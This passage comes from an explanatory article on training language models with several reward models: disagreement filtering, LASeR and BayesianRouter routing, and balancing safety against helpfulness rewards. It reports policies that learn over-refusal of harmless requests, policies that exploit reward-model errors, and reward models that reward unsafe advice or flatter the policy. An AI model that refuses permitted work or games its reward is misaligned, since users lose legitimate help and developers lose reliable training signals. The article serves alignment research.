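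When dangers are rare, taking the lowest rating can penalize many harmless answers. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers contain a danger that only the third judge detects, and that this judge also mistakenly gives a very low rating to 5% of the harmless answers. It then flags 595 answers, of which 495 are harmless. Taking the lowest rating would discourage all 595 and could teach the policy to refuse harmless requests. Dropping them would remove only about 6% of the data, but it would remove every dangerous answer.

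If each judge instead has an independent one-in-three chance of detecting each danger, all three detect about 4% of the dangers, none detects 30%, and they disagree about the other 67%. If training discards the disputed answers, it discourages only 4% of the dangerous answers and may still reward the 30% that every judge missed.

Real disagreements often arise because one judge is stricter than another. Liu and colleagues examined 25,600 answers from four training runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. The rule dropped about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that they should not, but the policy wrote that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99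 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. DeepSeek's low rating was correct under the rubric, but training did nothing to discourage the answer because the rule had dropped it.

A constant difference in strictness between judges resembles the arbitrary zero point of a reward model, and a developer could remove it by subtracting each judge's average rating before measuring disagreement. In another of the paper's examples, an answer names the correct hormone but leaves out part of the explanation, and the judges rate it 4.00 and 2.63. If GPT-4o-mini were usually one point more generous, the adjusted gap would be 0.37, and the answer would stay in training. The bone marrow answer would still have a gap of about two points and count as disputed.

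The HealthBench results give a small reason for concern about safety. On 132 prompts that involve a medical emergency, every trained policy for which Liu and colleagues report results did worse than the untrained one, which scored 0.381. The best combination scored 0.034 lower, and DeepSeek alone scored 0.011 lower. The overall score rose, so it doesn't show this loss. However, the sample is small, and nobody has traced the loss to dropped answers.

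Filtering on separate qualities can discard useful examples of bad answers in the same way. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, an answer claims that intermittent fasting cures diabetes and prevents cancer. It scored 6 for helpfulness, 3 for factuality and 7 for conciseness, and the filter discarded it.

### Sending disputes to people

A developer can keep the warning that disagreement provides by having a person judge the answers on which the models disagree. In the example with 10,000 answers, people who read the 595 flagged ones would find all 100 dangerous answers, compared with about six if they read 595 chosen at random.

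*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes scoring roughly 10,000 preference pairs with two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, and having a person review the pairs they disagreed about keeping. But Gemini's safety filter blocked some of the adversarial examples, so only GPT-4o judged them and no disagreement could trigger human review.

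Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, tested whether extra labels on disputed answers improve training. They looked for conflicts between a reward model and the policy, not between several reward models. For each answer, they calculated

conflict = | (r − mean of r) / sd of r − (log π − mean of log π) / sd of log π |

where r is the reward, π is the policy's probability of writing the answer, and the means and standard deviations (sd) cover several answers to the same prompt. The value is high when the reward model gives a high score to an answer that the policy was unlikely to write, or a low score to one it was likely to write.

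In their safety experiment, they trained the policy on seven categories of harm and the reward model on eight, with one in common. Neither model had seen examples of environmental damage, and the reward model gave a high score to advice on hiding the disposal of toxic chemicals. They collected new labels for the answers with the most conflict, using GPT-4o or a stronger reward model instead of human labellers. They then retrained the reward model and trained the policy with PPO.

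The table gives the results with GPT-4o's labels and the strictest threshold for conflict. Lower harm scores and higher helpfulness scores are better.

| Extra labels | Harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Randomly chosen answers | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| Answers with the most conflict | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Labelling the answers with the most conflict beat labelling the same number of random answers in all twelve comparisons. The size of the benefit is less certain. Raising the threshold reduces the number of answers labelled, but the harm score with random labels still improved from 2.04 to −1.46. Fewer random labels should not make a policy safer, so part of the difference probably comes from variation between runs. The harm score also does not measure over-refusal.

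These results may not carry over to disagreements between similar reward models. Gleave and Irving found that using such disagreements to select comparisons for labeling worked no better than selecting them at random. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues deliberately gave the policy and the reward model different knowledge, which may have made disagreements between the two more informative.

### Learning from the dispute itself

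Disputed cases can be the most useful ones when a trusted label is available. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sampled several predictions for each example from one model and found that training on only the 61 examples where the predictions differed worked about as well as supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset. GRPO helps explain this, because when the predictions for an example are all right or all wrong, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly keeps only prompts on which four vision-language models give conflicting answers. In both cases the disagreement is about the answer, not the reward, so a label or rubric can still settle which answer is better.

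Another approach keeps the conflict in the training data and gives the policy information about it as an input. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for image generators in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*. A generated picture may be attractive but fail to match the prompt. If the first of two pictures is better by two points on attractiveness but worse by one point on matching the prompt, it wins overall when the two scores have equal weight. Ordinary DPO then trains the model to imitate the first picture's weaker match to the prompt as well as its attractiveness.

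Jang and colleagues instead give the model a list of results as an extra input, here "win" for attractiveness and "lose" for matching. They multiply each margin by +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which turns +2 and −1 into +2 and +1, so both margins now agree with the label. After training, the developer asks for a picture that wins on every quality. A model trained this way on conflicting pairs alone did better than one trained with standard DPO on randomly chosen pairs.

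The experiments did not cover language models or safety. The method also assumes that each score measures a desirable quality. If two judges rate the same quality and one is wrong, the policy learns that judge's mistake under a separate label, and asking for answers that both judges prefer brings the mistake back.

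## What happens when training switches from one reward model to another?

Combining reward models, or discarding cases where they disagree, requires running all of them on every answer. A developer can avoid most of that computation by choosing one reward model for each batch or preference pair, which researchers call routing. The simplest version chooses at random. Two newer methods, LASeR and BayesianRouter, use the policy's training loss to choose the next reward model. In their developers' own tests, each did slightly better on reasoning than training with any single reward model, but neither group measured the safety of the trained policy.

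### Random switching

Suppose a developer picks one of four reward models at random for each preference pair, and three of the four prefer the first answer. Over many similar pairs, about three-quarters of the labels will favour the first answer. Let p be that share, and let m be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the first answer against the second. The average loss is then

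−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = p, which gives

m = log( p / (1 − p) )

If three in four labels favor the same response, m settles at log 3, or about 1.10. With an even split, the labels cancel and m settles at zero. If the reward models are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so m has no finite limit. Random switching therefore works like a soft label, and the policy moves less when the reward models disagree more.

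The size of the reduction depends on β. When β is 1, training with a value of 1.10 triples the odds of the first answer against the second. When β is 0.1, the same value multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is too large a factor to be much of a restraint.

Averaging the scores before labelling the pair removes this limit. In the earlier example, models A, B and C had margins of +2, +1 and −4. With random switching, two labels out of three favour the first answer, so m settles at 0.69. With averaging, the margin is −0.33, so every label favours the second answer and the loss keeps pushing the policy towards it without limit. Random switching uses only each model's ranking of the two answers, so C's wide scale gives it no extra influence.

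The contrast between random switching and averaging applies to methods that train on labels. Dr. GRPO trains on the scores without rescaling them, so switching randomly between reward models produces the same update on average as using their mean score, but with more noise. The same reward model must still score every answer in a group, because scores from different models have different zero points.

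The calculation for soft labels assumes that the policy sees many similar pairs and that training runs until the loss stops falling. The votes that p measures can also be wrong. In the earlier painkiller example, two of three judges preferred the dangerous answer, so random switching would still push the policy towards it until m reached 0.69. If all the reward models make the same mistake, m has no upper limit.

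Random switching also produces labels that are only as accurate as the average reward model's. The four models in Wu and Lu's pool averaged 84.1% accuracy on their RewardBench 2 pairs, while the best reached 87.7%. When Wu and Lu trained policies, random switching did worse than the average of the four single-model runs on all five of their tests. In Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning experiments, random switching scored 74.7% and the single models averaged 73.6%, but the random-switching policy trained for 25 rounds and the single-model policies for 10. So there is no good evidence yet that soft labels help on their own.

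### How LASeR chooses a reward model

LASeR, which Nguyen and colleagues released in October 2024 and revised in July 2025, treats the choice of reward model as a multi-armed bandit problem. In such a problem, an agent repeatedly picks one option from a set and observes a payoff (Chen, Lv and Xie, *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2026). It has to balance picking options with high past payoffs (exploitation) against trying options it has less information about (exploration). In LASeR, the options are the reward models, and each batch of 16 prompts goes through four steps.

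1. The system turns each prompt into a list of numbers, using the policy's own internal representation, and averages the lists into a summary, c.
2. It calculates an expected payoff for each reward model on prompts like these, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the reward model with the highest total.
3. The policy writes 30 answers to each prompt, the chosen reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting preference pairs.
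4. The system takes the negative of the training loss, rescales it to between 0 and 1 by comparison with past batches, and records it as that reward model's payoff.

The total in the second step comes from an algorithm called LinUCB:

total for reward model k = c · θₖ + α · √(cᵀ Aₖ⁻¹ c)

Here θₖ contains the weights that predict the payoff, Aₖ records the kinds of prompt on which the system has already used the model, and α sets the size of the bonus. If every batch had the same one-number summary, c = 1, the formula would reduce to

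total payoff so far / (n + 1) + α / √(n + 1)

after n uses, ignoring the random starting values. With α = 1, a reward model that has earned 4.8 over eight uses gets 0.53 + 0.33 = 0.87. One that has earned 1.6 over three uses gets 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. The system picks the second, although its average payoff is lower, because it has tried it less often.

### LASeR's results on reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with four chat models as reward models and tested it on StrategyQA (common-sense questions), GSM8K and MMLU. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

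| Source of the labels | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 80.4 | 69.4 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| Zephyr, the top model on RewardBench | 84.3 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen, the best single model in hindsight | 84.8 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 75.1 |
| Random switching | 84.4 | 72.0 | 67.9 | 74.7 |
| Switching in a fixed order | 83.9 | 72.9 | 68.0 | 75.0 |
| Mean score of all four | 83.0 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
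| Weighted mean, with weights updated in training | 83.3 | 72.0 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
| Only the pairs with most agreement | 84.0 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 75.4 |
| LASeR | 86.0 | 74.8 | 68.2 | 76.3 |

LASeR has the highest average, 1.2 points above the best single model and 2.7 above the mean-score ensemble. It also trained about twice as fast as the ensemble, which has to run all four reward models. Nguyen and colleagues repeated three methods with five random seeds, and LASeR's leads over Zephyr and the agreement method were larger than the variation between seeds. They did not repeat the runs with Qwen or with random switching.

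The mean score is a weak baseline here because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, it is sensitive to differences in the size of the scores. The agreement method, which finished second, avoids this problem by using only rankings. It samples 100 pairs for each prompt and keeps the ten on which the reward models agree most, which makes it a form of the filtering discussed in the previous section.

LASeR's advantage on these tests more likely comes from varying the mix of reward models, and using those that yielded higher bandit rewards more often, than from matching reward models to prompts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced LinUCB with Exp3, an algorithm that ignores the prompts, the average score was 76.4%, as good as with LinUCB. Within a dataset such as GSM8K, the average of 16 shuffled prompts looks much the same from one batch to the next, so it gives LinUCB little information for choosing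 a reward model.

The prompts may matter more when they are varied. On WildChat, where each batch contained only one type of request, an LLM judge preferred the LASeR policy's answers to the Zephyr-trained policy's in 56% of comparisons and to the mean-score policy's in 73%. LASeR used Qwen for about half of the mathematical requests but much less for creative writing, which fits Qwen's strengths on RewardBench.

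### How BayesianRouter chooses a reward model

Wu and Lu proposed BayesianRouter in October 2025 to fix three weaknesses they saw in LASeR: it picks one reward model for a whole batch, starts with no knowledge of the reward models' strengths, and often stops exploring too soon. BayesianRouter instead chooses a reward model for each preference pair and begins with an offline stage before policy training.

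In the offline stage, Wu and Lu ran all four reward models on about 50,000 labelled preference pairs and recorded which ones were right. They then trained a small language model to turn each pair into a list of numbers, h, and gave each reward model its own list of weights, Eₖ. The product h · Eₖ is an ability score that estimates how well reward model k will judge that pair. Whenever one reward model was right and another was wrong, training reduced the loss

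−log σ(score of the model that was right − score of the model that was wrong)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but it compares reward models instead of answers. It learns only from answer pairs on which the reward models disagree, since a pair that every model ranks correctly doesn't show which model is better. A second, smaller part of the training uses all the answer pairs to predict whether each reward model will be right.

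During the policy's training, the router treats the weights as uncertain. For each reward model, it keeps a normal distribution around Eₖ, draws a random set of weights from it, and uses them to score the new pair. The reward model with the highest score supplies the label. This method, called Thompson sampling, lets the router keep trying reward models whose weights are uncertain, because a wide distribution sometimes produces a high score. After the policy is updated, the router calculates a payoff, which is the batch's average loss minus the loss on that pair, again rescaled to between 0 and 1. It uses this payoff to shift and narrow the chosen reward model's distribution.

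Wu and Lu gave the offline estimates a lot of weight. In a version with a single weight and h = 1, their settings amount to a starting variance of 0.02 and a noise variance of 1, so after one payoff the new estimate is

(50 × old estimate + payoff) / 51

The offline stage would count as much as 50 payoffs. The caution is sensible because the offline ability scores and the payoffs are in different units. The payoffs lie between 0 and 1, while the ability scores have an arbitrary zero point because only differences between them affect the offline loss.

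### BayesianRouter's results

The table compares policies that Wu and Lu trained from the same Llama 3 starting point. The first two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's on tests of general quality. The last two show accuracy.

| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.00% | 50.00% | 67.63% | 54.29% |
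| GRM-Llama only | 61.86% | 64.80% | 74.22% | 57.03% |
| Skywork-Qwen only | 60.37% | 62.00% | 74.53% | 56.28% |
| Random switching | 58.39% | 61.20% | 73.46% | 56.07% |
| Majority vote of four | 60.75% | 63.40% | 74.22% | 56.71% |
| All four, disputed pairs given less weight | 61.74% | 63.60% | 74.30% | 56.43% |
| LASeR | 60.50% | 62.40% | 74.00% | 56.35% |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 61.61% | 64.40% | 74.68% | 56.85% |
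| BayesianRouter, no offline stage | 60.99% | 63.20% | 74.37% | 56.64% |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23% | 66.20% | 75.66% | 57.39% |

BayesianRouter leads on all four tests and on a fifth, MT-Bench. Its lead over the best single reward model is about 15 of the 1,319 questions on GSM8K and 10 of the 2,809 on MMLU. Wu and Lu do not report repeated runs, so some of this lead could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all of it because BayesianRouter leads on every test.

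LASeR does much worse here than in its developers' tests. On GSM8K it scored 74.00%, below the 74.53% of the best single reward model, and using GRM-Llama throughout would have given better results than LASeR on every test. One possible reason is that Wu and Lu's reward models are closer in quality, so choosing among them matters less. Another is that their policy made a single pass through the training data, which gave LASeR about 470 batches of GSM8K problems to learn from, compared with more than 4,000 in the original experiments. That is very few batches for estimating 4,096 weights per reward model, which LASeR has to do because its summary of a batch contains 4,096 numbers.

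### What a low training loss means

Both methods treat a reward model as useful when the policy's loss on its labels is low. A low loss means the policy can fit the labels easily, but the labels can still be wrong. Suppose the policy prefers the worse of two answers, with m = 1 in that answer's favour. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model makes the same mistake and 1.31 if it labels the pair correctly, so the mistaken model gets the higher payoff.

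The choice of reward model can reinforce itself. Training on a reward model's labels moves the policy towards that model's preferences, which lowers the loss on its next labels and makes the system more likely to choose it again. Wu and Lu found that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches. They attribute this to the small number of observations and the similarity of the prompts, but the feedback loop may also contribute. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that LASeR might favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy, because language models tend to rate their own writing more highly.

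Simple rules are especially easy to fit. For example, a reward model that always prefers a refusal gives perfectly consistent labels, which a policy could learn quickly. A router that chooses reward models based on the loss might then use this one more and more, causing over-refusal, though nobody has tested this.

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wu and Lu acknowledge that the payoff may favour "easy" reward models. In defence, they argue that a flattering reward model has a low loss only on a narrow range of answers, so its loss should jump when other reward models move the policy elsewhere. That depends on the other models not sharing its bias. They also argue that good reward models are consistent, which makes their labels easier to learn, but the same is true of a reward model that always prefers the longer answer.

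Experiments offer some support for using the loss as a guide. Nguyen and colleagues tried a payoff based on the correct answers, equal to the accuracy of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The resulting policy averaged 73.9% on the three reasoning tests, well below both ordinary LASeR and random switching. Knowing the right answers probably didn't in itself make the choice worse, but this payoff is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, so it may have given the bandit too little information.

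In a more direct test, Wu and Lu replayed 2,939 RewardBench 2 pairs as training data, let each method choose which reward model would label each pair, and checked the labels against the correct ones.

| How the reward model was chosen | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| At random | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
| BayesianRouter, no offline stage | 85.68% |
| GRM-Llama every time | 87.65% |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 87.92% |
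| BayesianRouter | 88.23% |

The two methods that rely on the loss alone improved on random choice by just over one percentage point, about a third of the gap between random choice and the best single model. The loss is therefore a weak guide to correctness on these pairs. Most of BayesianRouter's accuracy comes from its offline stage, which learned from correct labels. Adding the loss to that stage produced nine more correct labels out of 2,939.

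The weakness arises partly because some pairs are harder to fit than others, whichever reward model labels them. Wu and Lu removed this effect by calculating the loss that each of the four models' labels would produce on the same pair. They set the payoff to 1 if the chosen model's loss was no higher than the average and to 0 otherwise. Without any offline stage, this payoff raised the share of correct labels to 87.72%.

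That result reflects the policy more than the reward models, because the payoff measures agreement with the policy. A pair has only two possible labels, so a model's loss is at or below the average exactly when its label matches the policy's current preference or when all four models agree. The payoff worked because the policy preferred the right response often enough on these pairs. It would favour the wrong reward models on a subject where the policy preferred the wrong responses. It also requires running all four models on every pair, which removes the main saving from switching.

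### Unfamiliar data, maths and safety

The offline stage works far better on data similar to its training data. The router was trained on two datasets, including HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. On new pairs from HelpSteer3, the reward model it picked was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. The router was not trained on RewardBench 2. The second column of the table gives the accuracy of the best single model for each row.

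| RewardBench 2 domain | Best single model | Offline router | Majority vote | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.33% | 84.85% | 77.74% | 79.94% |
| Precise instructions | 70.92% | 65.60% | 67.73% | 65.96% |
| Maths | 90.05% | 86.83% | 85.75% | 82.80% |
| Safety | 97.60% | 96.20% | 96.50% | 92.80% |
| Focus | 95.73% | 92.07% | 90.85% | 87.80% |
| All pairs | 87.65% | 87.92% | 85.64% | 84.48% |

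The router labelled eight more of the 2,939 pairs correctly than the best single model did. It was less accurate than the specialist in four of the five domains, and on precise instructions it did no better than random choice. On maths, using Skywork-Qwen every time would have been about three points more accurate. Choosing the best model for each domain would have labelled 89.6% of the pairs correctly, more than even the full BayesianRouter, but that figure relies on knowing the best models in hindsight.

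Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they used about 3,000 RewardBench examples to train a classifier that chose between reward models. The policy trained with its choices averaged 74.6% on reasoning, slightly less than one trained with random switching. Past performance on labelled data evidently helps in choosing a reward model only when the new prompts and answers resemble the old ones, and a policy's answers change throughout training.

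The offline router mislabelled 38 of 1,000 safety pairs, compared with 24 for GRM-Gemma, the most accurate of the four. These figures measure only the accuracy of the labels. About a third of the pairs in the replay experiment were safety pairs, but Wu and Lu tested the resulting policies only on general quality, mathematics and knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues say that LASeR does not address safety or weigh it against task performance. Reasoning scores could stay the same even if a router shifted towards a reward model that favours refusing.

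### Newer ways to switch

Another approach switches only when the usual reward model is unsure. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (Xu, 2025), a fast reward model scores most pairs and sends the uncertain ones to a stronger, more expensive LLM judge. On reward-model benchmarks, this did better than sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The judge gets the pairs whose labels it is most likely to change, but it can't correct mistakes the reward model makes confidently, because those pairs are never sent to it.

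In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the bandit with an LLM agent. For each prompt, the agent picks a suitable reward from a library. If it finds none, it can download another reward model from the internet or write a verifier in code. The policy then trains on that reward with GRPO. Llama and Qwen policies trained this way scored higher on average across tests of maths, code, translation and chat than those trained with any single reward model or with GPT-5 as the judge. Feng and colleagues did not measure safety.

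Much of the gain in reasoning comes from the verifiers, since preventing the agent from writing them lowered scores on maths and code. Formatting also inflates the improvement. The Qwen policy's score on GSM8K rose from 32% to 94%, which accounts for more than a third of its average gain. On the same test, three policies trained with scalar reward models scored zero because they wrote their answers in the format that a different dataset required. When Feng and colleagues had the system pick rewards at random, the policies did worse on almost every test. Picking this way is harsher than switching randomly among general reward models, because it could apply a reward built for one task to another.

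Feng and colleagues also tested the agent's choices separately, on 398 cases from RewardBench 2 with one good answer and three bad ones. The agent, here GPT-5.1, read the case and descriptions of 50 reward models and picked the one most likely to succeed. Its choices succeeded in 90.4% of cases, compared with 87.2% for the best single model. The agent relies on the descriptions, which the researchers acknowledge may be outdated or written to attract it.

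On maths, the agent's choices solved 25 of the 35 cases, and the best single model solved 21. On safety, the agent's choices solved 100 of the 104 cases, one fewer than the best single model. A perfect choice among the 50 reward models would also have solved 101, because none of them succeeded on the other three.

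## What happens when a safety reward and a helpfulness reward conflict?

Routing assumes that all the reward models measure the same quality, some better than others. Developers also train reward models for different qualities, most often helpfulness and safety. If these two models disagree about an answer that explains how to build a bomb, both may be working as intended, and the developer has to decide which score counts. The developer can add the scores with weights, use a gate (a rule that lets one score replace the other), or train only on preference pairs where both scores favour the same answer. Each method has made policies safer, but few of the experiments also measured over-refusal, and even fewer measured reasoning.

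### Why train two models that disagree?

Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2, a family of chat models it released in 2023. According to the *Llama 2* paper (2023), annotators followed different guidelines for each quality, so bomb-making instructions could count as helpful and still be unsafe. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on pairs where the annotators called one answer "significantly better".

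| Reward model | Safety pairs | Helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.3% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 89.9% | 80.7% |

These accuracies mean the two models scored different answers higher on between 4% and 16% of the safety pairs and between 16% and 55% of the helpfulness pairs. The helpfulness model does well on safety partly because Meta also trained it on safety comparisons.

Meta suspected that the conflict between helping and refusing would confuse a single reward model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tested this by training reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data, or both. The models trained on both did not consistently come close to the accuracy of the specialised ones. Surprisingly, the harmlessness-trained models beat the helpfulness-trained ones on tests where the worse answer looks helpful but is imprecise or wrong.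 Preferences for safe answers and for careful ones may therefore overlap.

### How a weight decides when to refuse

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. The user could be the owner or a thief. The helpfulness model gives full instructions a score of 3 and a refusal 0, and the safety model gives the instructions 0 and the refusal 2. With a weight w on safety, the reward is

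reward = (1 − w) · helpfulness + w · safety

The instructions get a reward of 3(1 − w) and the refusal gets 2w, so the refusal scores higher when w is above 0.6. A DPO label would flip at that point. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 1, the change is gradual. Training multiplies the odds of the instructions over the refusal by 1.6 at w = 0.5 and by 0.37 at w = 0.8.

As with averaging, the scales of the two models also matter. If the safety model's scores were twice as large, the refusal would win once w reached 0.43, so equal weights would produce a refusal instead of instructions.

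Adjusting the weight cannot correct a safety model's mistakes about which requests are dangerous. On a request for bomb-making instructions, the safety model might score refusal six points higher than compliance, so refusal would get the higher combined reward once w exceeds 0.33. With any weight between 0.33 and 0.6, the combined reward would then favour helping the driver and refusing the bomb-maker. But if the safety model also scores refusal six points higher when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen program, any weight that leads to refusing the bomb-maker also leads to refusing the programmer.

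A compromise answer can also get the highest combined score. Advice to call a locksmith might score 2 for helpfulness and 1.4 for safety, which makes it the highest-scoring of the three answers when w is between about 0.42 and 0.77. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives a real example in which a user asked a small Qwen model for sexually explicit writing. The version trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused outright, while the version trained with a weight of 0.5 declined the explicit content but offered to write a romantic scene.

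### Equal weights in GRPO

In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used a reward model that scores each answer from 0 to 1 on politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They used GRPO to train Qwen policies with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on an equally weighted sum of the four scores. They trained the policies on 6,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and tested them on 1,000 more.

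Safety scores rose most, from 0.42 to 0.70 for the smallest policy and from 0.67 to 0.85 for the largest. The other scores rose by 0.03 to 0.13. The same reward model produced these scores and the training signal, so the scores would also rise if the policies had learned to exploit its errors. A small human evaluation offers some independent support. Three annotators compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model in 72% of cases and the original in 10%.

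Li and colleagues also trained a reward model that predicts only the combined score. The resulting policy was slightly safer, at 0.72, but its meaningfulness was 0.02 lower and it refused somewhat more than necessary. They conclude that separate scores keep the goals in balance. But GRPO receives only the total in both cases, so two reward models that predicted the total perfectly would train identical policies. Any real benefit must come from predicting the total more accurately, and differences this small could also be due to chance.

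### The Llama 2 gate

In a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score can make up for any safety score. Meta ruled this out for most dangerous requests by tagging prompts that might lead to unsafe answers and applying the following rule:

reward = safety score, if the prompt has a tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, and this threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers. If it caught the same share for untagged prompts, nearly half of the unsafe answers would still receive their helpfulness score.

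A fixed threshold makes sense only if a given safety score represents the same level of safety for every prompt, which Bradley–Terry training does not ensure. Meta therefore added a second loss that trained the safety model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. This raised the share of unsafe answers caught at a threshold of 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. The lower threshold of 0.15 misses more unsafe answers but flags fewer safe ones.

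In ordinary use, safe answers probably make up a larger share of what the gate flags than its 89% precision suggests. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety comparisons were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold flagged about 5% of the safe answers. If only 100 of 10,000 answers to untagged prompts were unsafe, the gate would catch 55 of them and also flag about 530 safe answers. The number of safe answers flagged may be lower, because safe answers to ordinary prompts are easier to recognise than safe answers to hostile ones.

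Meta then converted the selected score R back to an unbounded scale and whitened it, which normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

final reward = whiten( log( R / (1 − R) ) )

Whitening was meant to stabilise training and keep the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. Before whitening, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.90 gets a reward of 2.20 if its safety score is 0.16, but −1.82 if its safety score is 0.14. A safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets −2.94, which is lower than the unsafe answer's reward, and whitening does not change that order. Because the rule compares scores from two models as if they shared a scale, it does not guarantee that unsafe answers rank last.

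On tagged prompts, the helpfulness score has no effect. If a harmless prompt is tagged by mistake, only the safety model can discourage a needless refusal, and helpfulness data made up just a tenth of its training mix. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a commentary on the release, argued that Meta's method needed work when one score is high and the other low.

Meta measured how safety training affected refusals by holding the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and raising the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. The average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the model refused harmless requests more often. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on a set of 210 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The experiment varied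 the amount of safety data but not the gate, and Meta published no comparison between the gate and a weighted sum.

### Adding rules to a helpfulness model

OpenAI tested a method that keeps the helpfulness score on every prompt and adds a correction for safety. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, define the reward as

total reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

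Most of the features φᵢ are an LLM judge's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user, or provides what the user asked for. A written policy states which requests the model should refuse briefly, which it should refuse sympathetically (such as requests about self-harm), and which it should answer. Each kind of request has its own rules for ranking answers.

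To set the weights wᵢ, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts and minimised

loss = max( 0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer )

Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions 3 points and a polite refusal 0. The loss reaches zero only when the correction favours the refusal by at least 4 points. The right weights therefore depend on the helpfulness model's margins, and a developer who replaces that model should refit the weights. With about 20 weights for each kind of request, refitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

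The table compares three large models trained with PPO. Researchers who knew the safety policy well rated the answers for the first two columns. The third column uses an automatic check on unsafe requests from WildChat.

| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers on WildChat | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 75.9% | 38.5% |
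| Reward model with human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 75.6% | 39.8% |
| Helpfulness model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 74.4% | 38.8% |

Training with rules instead of human safety labels reduced over-refusal by about 12 percentage points but increased unsafe answers by almost three. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules based on an F1 score that weights the two measures equally. Given the same ratings, a developer who considers one unsafe answer worse than five needless refusals would prefer the human labels. On the WildChat requests, the policy trained with rules gave unsafe answers about 4% of the time, about 20 times as often as the policy trained with human labels. The differences on MMLU and GPQA are close to the measurement error.

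The first policy trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the test, because the comparison data contained too few low-rated refusals of harmless prompts. Mu and colleagues fixed the data before the run in the table. In tests on a smaller policy, they also added the rules to the reward model trained on human labels, which reduced over-refusals by 16%. Adding rules can therefore make an overcautious reward model less cautious, as well as make a permissive one safer.

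### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, let the type of prompt determine the reward. They taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason before answering, then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward came from one of the GRM reward models. On harmful prompts, it came from a moderation system that scores text for several kinds of harm. If m is the highest of those scores for the final answer, then

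safety reward = 1 if m is below 0.1, otherwise 1 − m

GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so the safety and helpfulness scores are never compared with each other and need not share a scale. The mix of prompts, rather than a weight, sets the balance between the two rewards. As Kim and colleagues raised the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, the policy resisted more attacks, but it also refused more harmless requests and wrote less reasoning.

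Training on harmful prompts alone made the policy refuse almost everything and shortened its reasoning. The safety reward allows this because "I'm sorry", an irrelevant remark and an empty answer can all earn the full point. Once every answer in a group earns the full point, the prompt no longer affects the policy. Adding harmless prompts that look harmful reduced refusals without making the policy less safe.

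### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

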